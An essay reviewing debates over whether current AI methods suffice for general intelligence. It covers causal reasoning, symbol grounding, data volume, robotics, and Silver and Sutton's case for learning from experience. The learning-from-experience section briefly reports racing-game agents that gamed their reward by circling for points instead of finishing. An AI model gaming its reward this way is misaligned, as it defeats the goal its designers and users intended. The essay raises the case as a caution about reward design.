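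Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models talk about causality without being causal. On their account, a model answers correctly when its training text contains the relevant causal facts, and it learns correlations between those facts. This explains well how models answer questions about smoking and cancer, but it is less convincing for Lampinen's text game, where the prompt did not contain the correct rule and the model had to discover it by experiment.

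Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, uses letters for variables so that models get no help from familiar names. The model reads which variables are correlated and has to decide whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models did little better than chance. Further training on such problems raised their scores, but they failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. This was good evidence that the models of the time had not learned the general rule, but we can infer little from it about models that have since learned to reason at length.

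In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had language models choose their own experiments to work out which objects switch on a machine, a task that psychologists use with children. The models reliably found the answer when any one of the right objects was enough, but struggled when the machine needed several together, even with equally good evidence. Adults show a similar bias, so the failure does not distinguish language models from people. Making the models list possible explanations and eliminate them reduced the bias, which suggests that part of the problem was how they searched.

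GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, which AGI Society cites as independent evidence, shows that the model can learn what its own actions do in unfamiliar games. The games do not test whether a model can recognise that a hidden factor, such as resistance to a disease, has distorted a set of records. Success on them therefore cannot replace a new test like the one Jin and colleagues devised.

### Why robust agents need causal models

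A purely statistical predictor can go wrong when conditions change. In the medical example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received the drug. A predictor based on the old records would predict that 74% of them will survive, but only 25% will. A doctor who knows how resistance, symptoms and treatment affect one another can work out the new figure.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Their theorem differs from the 2025 result about agents with multi-step goals, because here the agent makes a single decision that does not affect its surroundings. It assumes that:

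- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what change has occurred, but cannot retrain.
- The agent does well after every local change, meaning one that fixes or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes.

For almost all such problems, an observer who knows the agent's best decisions under all these changes can recover the whole causal model of the variables that affect the agent's reward.

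In the two-lamp example, suppose an agent that cannot see the lamps bets on whether Y is on. A correct bet on "on" pays 3 and a correct bet on "off" pays 1, so the agent should choose "on" whenever the probability that Y is on exceeds 1/4. An experimenter announces that she will force X on with probability *p* and otherwise force Y off. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is on is *p*, and the agent should switch to "on" when *p* passes 1/4. If a hidden coin sets both lamps, the probability is only *p*/2, and the agent should switch when *p* passes 1/2. The value of *p* at which the agent switches therefore shows which design it believes in, without anyone having to look inside it.

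Even if an agent is imperfect, as long as it always comes within δ of the best expected reward, the observer can recover an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. This model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions after such changes.

Pearl's supporters can cite the theorem as support for his first premise, that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge. Defenders of current methods can reply, as they can to the 2025 theorem, that nobody would need to build a causal model into the network by hand. Training across many environments even rewards a network for learning one.

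Both readings are correct, but neither settles whether current training is enough. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee success, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify the model. The theorem also assumes more robustness than people have. Lampinen and colleagues note that medical researchers still argue about hidden common causes in their own data. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model, so human-level general intelligence may not require the complete one.

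### Where experiments are impossible

Pearl accepted in 2023 that text can contain information from the upper two of his three levels, but he has remained sceptical. According to StationLM's summary, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he told the podcaster Sam Harris in January 2026 that more data and computation would not provide the breakthroughs in causal reasoning that AGI needs, again because of the mathematical limits of the three levels. Given his 2023 concession, those limits can still apply to discovering causes that nobody has written down, but only for a system that cannot experiment.

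Pearl himself described to Mackenzie how a machine might go further by choosing its next experiment, revising part of its theory based on the result, and repeating the process, as scientists do. He thought no machine could do this in 2023 but expected that general AI would eventually surpass scientists this way. Astra did something similar on a small scale when it wrote a program to check its predictions about a maze.

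Such experiments are impossible for many important questions. Pearl's example is what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, which no agent can try in a sandbox. He proposes an inference engine that takes causal assumptions, a question and data, then either gives a formula for the answer or reports that the question cannot be answered from the data. Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that it is still a good idea to give agents this kind of engine.

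A language model could call such an engine as it calls a code interpreter, so needing one would not refute the claim that pretraining, post-training and a scaffold are enough. The engine would still depend on the assumptions it is given. A language model can propose plausible assumptions from what people have written, but if the literature has missed a common cause of smoking and some disease, the engine will calculate a precise answer from the wrong causal model.

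## Bodies, senses and the meaning of words

A model trained only on text can explain how smoking causes disease although it has never seen smoke. Critics who think this matters for general intelligence make three different claims:

- Words mean nothing to a system that has no sensory contact with the things they refer to.
- Intelligence is built on perception and movement, so a system without a body lacks the foundation for the rest.
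- Text carries too little information about the world.

A camera might answer the first and third objections, but the second seems to call for a robot.

### A dictionary and an octopus

The first claim is known as the symbol grounding problem, where "grounding" means the connection between words and the things they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it, as codebreakers do, but a person with no first language would keep looking up meaningless signs without ever learning what any of them meant.

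Harnad thought that some words could be grounded through other words, without their own sensory contact. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad suggested that neural networks could ground the basic words by learning which features of an image distinguish a horse from a donkey. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI. His argument also applies to a network that learns from text alone, but a network trained on labelled pictures is part of his solution.

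Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into an argument about language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. The argument has three steps:

1. Meaning connects words to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives the words and nothing else.
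3. Therefore it cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

In their illustration, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything on land. Then it cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

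A reader blind from birth is in the octopus's position with respect to colour words. Such a reader can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that ripe tomatoes are red, but could not pick a red card out of a pile unaided. Bender and Koller say the octopus could not pick out the right object either. Yet hardly anyone would say that the blind reader doesn't know what "red" means. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

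So a person can understand some words without being able to perceive what they refer to. But the blind reader can build an understanding of "red" from other words, which are already grounded in touch, hearing and years of conversation. The octopus has no grounded words to start from, so the blind reader's case does not show that the octopus could understand words too.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models do much better, but most have learned from more than text, so they do not cleanly test the argument. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also train on photographs or on signs of whether a conversation succeeded. They accept that a model might learn what programs do from a collection of code that contains tests pairing inputs with outputs, if the model is equipped to recognise those tests. Their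 argument therefore rules out, at most, scaling up pretraining on text alone.

Showing that a system's words lack meaning does not show that the system lacks intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists grounding among the requirements for general intelligence, but accepts that an ungrounded system can produce answers that seem appropriate. If those answers are good enough, the system could still meet any definition of AGI based on performance. Harnad's later article *Language writ large* suggests that constraints inherent in language may partly explain how ChatGPT does so well without sensory grounding.

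### Can text and pictures be matched without labels?

Bender and Koller's second case is harder for their own argument. A model receives large amounts of text and many photographs, but nothing indicates which words go with which pictures. They think the model could not answer a question about how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

It might be possible to connect a language model's words to the things they name if text and pictures have the same structure. Suppose the model's vectors for "horse" and "zebra" are 1 unit apart, and "truck" is 5 units from "horse" and 6 from "zebra". A separate vision network has sorted its photographs into three unnamed groups. Groups P and Q are 1 unit apart, and R is 5 units from P and 6 from Q. Matching P to "horse", Q to "zebra" and R to "truck" is the only way to preserve all three distances, and finding that match requires no labelled pictures.

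Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks do develop such a common structure. According to their platonic representation hypothesis, networks represent the same things in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, even if one learned from text and another from images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the suggested end point of this convergence as "a shared statistical model of reality". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to human brains, on the reasoning that if brains represent the same reality, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

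*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. Different measures of similarity also give conflicting results, and a network's depth or width may bias them. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier studies measured agreement only over whole groups of images or texts, and shows that choosing individual images can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language networks.

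Even rough convergence is evidence that text contains some information about the visible world. Matching words to pictures without labels requires much closer convergence, because a small error in the distances could match the word "horse" to pictures of donkeys. Developers do not need to match them this way, since the web is full of pictures with captions.

### What language models miss about a flower

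How much grounding matters is partly an empirical question. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a system trained on text and a grounded one show no measurable difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the purpose at hand.

Xu and colleagues looked for such differences in about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had already rated these words in two surveys, answering questions such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. The researchers asked four language models the same questions and checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of kinds of rating for which there was no credible evidence that the model fell short of this standard.

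| Model | Trained on images | General qualities, such as pleasantness or size (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models were worst at movement, perhaps because people seldom write down what their muscles do. Exposure to images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images.

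Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts appear to require considerable sensory and bodily experience. A later finding makes that less certain. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training a model on a sample of people's ratings can substantially improve the model's own ratings. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) presents this kind of training as an alternative to collecting huge amounts of images and other data. The training gives the model no sensory experience, so either the model had already learned most of the relevant information from text and only needed to learn how people use the scale, or the ratings are a poor measure of grounding.

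The most recent evidence comes from *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models were asked to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People tend to mention feelings and experiences, whereas the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. But when the models rated words on qualities the researchers named, such as emotion or colour, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

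The models can therefore describe much of how people experience these concepts when asked, but they don't do so unprompted. This difference from people could matter to a novelist or a therapist. It is weak evidence that the models lack an ability, because a system can understand justice well and still answer an open question with a dictionary-style definition.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun's argument about information does not depend on what "meaning" means. A Chinese technology site set out his figures in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026):

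- **Text.** A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about 3 bytes each, that is 60 to 90 trillion bytes.
- **Sight.** A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which gives 115 trillion bytes.

LeCun estimates that a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes (100 terabytes) each. He concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

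The arithmetic is right, but a count of bytes isn't enough to support the conclusion. If the number of bytes were what mattered, a model trained on text should already match a four-year-old. By age twenty, someone who is awake for 15 hours a day after age four will have taken in about seven times as much as the four-year-old, which is a large difference but hardly a fundamental one.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much a learner can use. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's reckoning and learns almost nothing. A physics textbook takes up perhaps a megabyte and records what many people needed centuries to work out. Most of what the eye takes in at one moment also repeats what it took in the moment before. LeCun's defenders can fairly reply that a network learns from this redundancy, since it could learn nothing from a video in which every frame was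 unpredictable. But then their case has to rest on what video teaches that text does not, such as how a cup slides, and byte totals don't measure that.

A stronger objection is that a child born blind receives none of the 10¹⁴ bytes and can still grow up to be a lawyer or a mathematician. General intelligence therefore does not require any particular amount of visual data. This objection does not extend to all bodily experience, because blind children still touch, hear and move.

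LeCun's conclusion also applies only to models trained on text, and many current models train on images and video too. Xu and colleagues note that even the version of Gemini they studied had learned from photographs, charts and videos. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun says that people upload about 10¹⁴ bytes to YouTube every 30 minutes. If so, video could easily make up the shortage of data he describes, and his argument supports training on more video as much as it supports a new design. To rule out models that predict video, he needs his separate claim that they waste capacity on irrelevant detail, which was his reason for proposing JEPA.

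### Robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. A common explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over many millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard only because they are new to it.

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT. According to *Brooks*, a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, he called sensing and moving the hard tasks and held that they constrain how the others can be solved. He thought a robot should "use the world as its own model" by constantly sensing it. On this view, researchers should work on sensing and moving before language.

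However, engineers need not develop abilities in the order that evolution did. Language models now solve olympiad problems without having learned to walk, so at least some advanced reasoning does not require learning physical skills first, although the models may have benefited indirectly from such skills by learning from text written by people with bodies. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which an agent could sense and act. Today's programming agents work in such environments.

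Developers have applied the methods behind language models to robots. A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network pretrained on text and images, which developers then train on recordings of robots at work so that it produces movements as well as words. Google's RT-2, from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and treated each step as a token. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for Google's earlier robot model, which suggests that pretraining on the web helps with physical tasks too. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms but often made mistakes.

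Household chores are hard for robots because the chance of a mistake grows with each object they handle. At V-JEPA 2's best success rate, 80% per object, a robot would clear a table of twelve objects without a failure only 7% of the time. If it could notice each failure and try each object up to three times, that figure would rise to 91%, provided it broke nothing. Teaching robots to recover from mistakes may therefore matter as much for progress as reducing their error rate.

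LeCun told an audience in India in February 2026 that no robot could yet do what a cat can. This is good evidence that physical skill lags far behind mathematics and programming, but it doesn't show that current methods can never produce it. Robots still have too little training data, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) notes that learning through real interaction can be costly, slow or unsafe. It also lists long-horizon planning as a major unsolved problem.

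### Does clumsiness count against intelligence?

Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues cited, could not carry a full cup across a room, but he could have told someone else how to do it. Bodily skill and knowledge of the physical world can each exist without the other, so a robot that spills tea may lack either the skill or the knowledge.

An experiment could test whether a robot fails at a household task because of poor physical control or because its model lacks everyday knowledge. The model would watch an unfamiliar kitchen through a camera and tell a person how to clear the table, and the person would follow its instructions literally. If the person clears the table safely but a robot running the same model does not, the problem is in the robot's hands or its control of them. That would count against general-purpose robots but not against the model's intelligence. If the person drops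 plates because the instructions were bad, the model lacks something that almost every adult knows, and its failure would count against it even under definitions of general intelligence that leave out physical work.

A model that could tell any cook or plumber what to do, but couldn't do the physical work itself, might be as intelligent as a person and still not meet the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

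## Learning from experience instead of human data

A model that advises cooks has learned most of what it knows from what people have written about cooking. Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, think that this way of learning limits what AI can become. The debate about their view involves three claims that people often run together:

- A system that learns from human data cannot go far beyond what people know.
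- An intelligent system keeps learning for as long as it runs.
- An intelligent system learns from little experience, as people do.

A system can learn without human data but still need a lot of practice and stop learning once it is trained. AlphaZero, David Silver's best-known example, needed tens of millions of practice games, and its weights were fixed during its matches.

### Copying a recipe and tasting the cake

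Suppose an agent has to choose an oven temperature for a cake. It gives 180°C a score of 2.2 and 160°C a score of 0, so it picks 180°C about 90% of the time. Most recipes recommend 180°C, but this oven runs hot, so cakes burn at that temperature and come out well at 160°C.

An agent that learns by imitation reads another recipe and raises the score of whatever the recipe recommends. An agent that learns by reinforcement bakes a cake and gets a reward of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is burnt. One standard rule is:

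change in score = step size × (reward − expected reward) × (1 − probability of the chosen action)

The score of the other temperature moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. At first the agent expects a reward of 0.1, because it picks the right temperature one time in ten. With a step size of 1, a single lesson has these effects:

| Lesson | Change in the score for 160°C | New probability of 160°C |
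|---|---|---|
| Reads a recipe that recommends 180 | −0.10 | 8% |
| Bakes at 180 and burns the cake | +0.01 | 10.2% |
| Bakes at 160 and gets a good cake | +0.81 | 36% |

Reading more recipes would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer, since the people who wrote them never used this oven. The agent learns the most from the good cake because that result was so unexpected. But it has to try 160 to get that result, and if reading had cut the probability of 160 to one in a million, it would probably never try it.

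### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI as a whole should move from recipes to cakes:

1. Human data can make a system competent at many tasks, but it does not contain discoveries that people have yet to make.
2. Developers have used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.
3. An agent that acts in the world produces new data, which becomes more advanced as the agent improves.
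4. Therefore superhuman ability in many important fields will have to come mainly from experience.

The first premise needs qualification, because a system can discover something new by combining things people already know, as when a new proof follows entirely from old axioms. Silver and Sutton have a stronger case in the empirical sciences. They write that an agent trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. Reading more books from that period would not have taught it quantum mechanics, which depended on experiments that nobody had yet done.

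Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions instead of from experts' advance judgments. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who eats the cake, not from an expert who approves the recipe without baking it. A system trained on the expert's approval cannot discover a method that the expert underrates. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps, adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction.

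Such measurements can go wrong. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents controlling boats in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. User feedback might correct such a mistake, but only if users notice it before it does much harm.

The argument rules out reaching superhuman intelligence through larger pretraining on human data or post-training that relies on human approval, but it doesn't rule out deep learning. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is a sufficient foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Sutton has since become more critical. When he and Javed launched their company, Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and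 inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

### Does a language model have a goal?

Sutton's more basic criticism of language models, in his 2025 interview with Patel, was that they have no goal in the world, which he considered necessary for intelligence. He argued that predicting the next token is not such a goal because the prediction does not change what comes next. Without a goal, no action is better or worse than another, so the model has no feedback to learn from. If a user's reply differs from what the model predicted, the model's weights do not change.

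This describes pretraining accurately, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model both a goal and feedback. A programming model that edits a file and runs the tests has changed something outside itself, and the test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. When Patel raised the similar case of mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. He is right that they differ, but that makes his objection that models get the wrong kind of experience, which is a weaker claim than that they get none.

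According to Transformer, models still struggle with open-ended situations that animals can handle, in which no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action produced the result. How far post-training can add new abilities is separately disputed.

Javed also objects that people choose the training tasks. He asked Sequoia Capital who would produce synthetic data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would first have to work out what data to generate for it, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need the experts. The objection is strong for skills that nobody understands yet but weaker for programming, where a model could write new problems and tests for itself.

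### What AlphaZero had that a cook lacks

The main precedent for learning without human data is a series of game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, started from the rules alone. It repeated a cycle:

1. A network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning.
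2. A search tries out continuations from those moves and usually finds a better choice than the network's first suggestion.
3. The program plays whole games against itself this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict who won.

The improved network then makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it, so better imitation of people did not mean stronger play.

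AlphaZero also applied the method to chess and shogi. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Silver and Sutton write that it found new strategies that changed how people play.

These results refute the claim that a system must start from human knowledge to surpass it. Whether the method works outside games depends on whether other domains supply what the games did. The table below compares games with goals that Silver and Sutton mention.

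| | Chess | A better cake | Less global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact, from the rules | Rough at best | Climate models, which are approximate |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss | Whether people enjoy it | Carbon dioxide levels, which countless other things affect |
| Time per attempt | Seconds | About an hour | Years |

Learning from experience can take more attempts than is practical in the real world. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. At an hour per cake, baking that many cakes in one oven would take 5,000 years. A company with a million ovens could do it in two days, but an agent learning to reduce carbon dioxide couldn't run its trials in parallel, because there is only one atmosphere, and its effect couldn't be distinguished from everyone else's.

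Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero never moved beyond closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They expect agents to do so now because language models can already use computers and reason about many subjects. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the broad abilities those models gained from human data.

A better simulator is one possible answer, and some self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed told Sequoia Capital that engineers have to keep comparing such simulators with real roads and correcting them. He would rather the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Sutton added that any program people write will describe a tiny world that leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what an investor across the table is thinking. MuZero learned its own simulator, but only of games.

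For now, the precedent applies best to mathematics and programming, where software can easily check an answer. AlphaProof is good evidence of this. Nobody has shown that the same method can learn medicine or management from scratch.

### Human data as a head start

Defenders of language models can accept that experience matters and still want to begin with human data. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10²⁵ of producing a particular five-token answer. It would almost never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reinforce. Pretraining makes sensible attempts common enough that some earn rewards. Chess avoids this problem because even two players moving at random will sometimes produce a winner.

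Sutton's objection to starting from human knowledge is practical. He worries that researchers who do so get stuck there. But he told Sequoia Capital that innate and learned knowledge should be "friends", and that future robots could start as copies of experienced ones. The current use of reinforcement learning counts against his worry, since the developers who relied most on human data now also train their models heavily by trial and error.

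### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is a separate requirement from learning from experience. AlphaZero learned entirely from experience and then stopped, while a model trained on human text could keep learning after release. Continual learning faces two technical obstacles. The better known is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

A toy network with two weights shows the cause. For task A, its output is the sum of both weights and should be 2. For task B, its output is the first weight alone and should be 3. After learning A, both weights are 1. Training on B then raises the first weight to 3, so the output for A becomes 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't change the second weight. Developers normally avoid this problem by mixing all the data together, which is difficult if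 new experience keeps arriving.

The other obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. Accuracy on each new pair fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The network continued to learn new pairs well when they used continual backpropagation, a method that repeatedly resets a very small share of the least useful units to new random weights.

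According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton believes catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The picture experiment does not establish that, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it remembered the old ones. In Sutton's broader design, the OaK architecture, every component learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size (Amii, *The OaK Architecture*, 2025). That could let well-tested weights change slowly while others adapt, but it still needs to be demonstrated at the scale of a language model.

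### Updating a model in use

Other researchers have reduced forgetting without abandoning language models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Jessy Lin and colleagues, uses a model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each token. When the model learns a new fact, the method changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. The model's score on general-knowledge questions fell by 11% after it learned new facts this way, compared with 89% after ordinary training and 71% with a popular method that trains a small add-on. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

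In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues put a worked example in a model's prompt, which improved its answers through in-context learning. They then trained the same model to answer that way without the example. Their models learned several skills in turn and forgot much less than models given ordinary training on the examples.

Cursor's autocomplete model, which Javed cited, learns from the consequences of its suggestions. In 2025 the company said it gives the model a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Making a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than making none only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases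 a version, collects reactions for about two hours and trains the next one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

These methods update neural networks that began with human data, so they are evidence that developers can add continual learning to current systems. None of them comes close to matching how much a person learns over a working life. The research experiments covered limited sets of facts and skills, and Cursor's model improves at one narrow task for its users as a group.

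### Must an intelligent system keep learning?

Sutton and Javed base this view on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One argument for this is that the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore can't store an accurate model of everything and has to keep adjusting a rough one to fit the part of the world it is in.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat an agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, like a pattern on the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life, so its world is always larger than the agent, however large it grows. The agent's goal, called interactivity, rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex but stays predictable from the agent's past. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their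 tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, whereas simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

The result depends heavily on the goal. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces an agent's errors compared with stopping, so an agent that stops learning is bound to score badly. The theory does not establish how much worse a cook or a programmer would do if they stopped learning.

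A medical case suggests that the need for continued learning depends on the task. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could not live independently. His reasoning drew on 27 years of earlier learning, much as a model's draws on its training. His case is evidence that someone can reason well without permanently learning new facts, but also that such a person could not hold most jobs.

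Amodei's alternative is to let models learn in context. A context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which a person would need about 50 hours to read. Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played the ARC games, so its results show how much a model can learn in context. Sutton does not count this as learning because the weights don't change, but he and Silver write in a footnote that adaptation may happen by any means, including in context. That definition is better because users care whether the system improves.

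An employee works about 2,000 hours a year. To cover that much experience, a system must compress it into notes, use far longer contexts or change its weights. Notes work well for facts about a body of code but poorly for a sense of what a particular editor likes, the kind of skill Patel says models fail to pick up. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, agrees with Sutton that systems need to keep learning. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he calls continual learning one of the last missing pieces. A direct test would give one copy of a model six months of records from a job in its context, train another copy on the same records, and compare both with a new employee after six months.

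### Hours at the wheel

The claim about efficiency usually starts with driving. Transformer cites 50 hours of supervised driving for a Florida teenager, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as many, plus billions more in simulation.

The comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo's cars could drive long before they had covered that distance. Unlike the teenager, the company has to show that its system is safer than people, which takes an enormous amount of driving because American roads have only about one death per 80 million miles. The teenager has also had 16 years, or about 88,000 waking hours, of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, compared with Waymo's 6.7 million hours on the road. If all of childhood counts as training, the ratio falls from 130,000 to about 76.

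Evolution may account for some of the rest. Amodei told Patel that pretraining belongs somewhere between human evolution and an individual's learning, so comparing it with one lifetime is unfair. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at DeepMind, suggested to Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. Newborns, for example, already prefer patterns that look like faces.

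But evolution cannot have passed on knowledge the way pretraining does. The human genome holds less than 800 megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain, whereas Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. Genes can supply good learning rules and useful preferences, but not a large store of knowledge. If those rules explain why children need so little data, better rules might let machines learn from less data too, and Sutton is looking for such rules. The evolution reply therefore offers an excuse for the inefficiency of current methods, but it doesn't show that the inefficiency is unavoidable or harmless.

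The inefficiency of language models is also not a reason to prefer Silver's approach. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 40 years would play 146,000 games, and AlphaZero needed 300 times as many. Learning from experience removes the need for human data, but it can require much more practice.

### What Ineffable Intelligence has shown

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to test his view at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia has invested in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a "superlearner" that learns everything from its own experience, with no pretraining. This goes further than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs.

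The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Three of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

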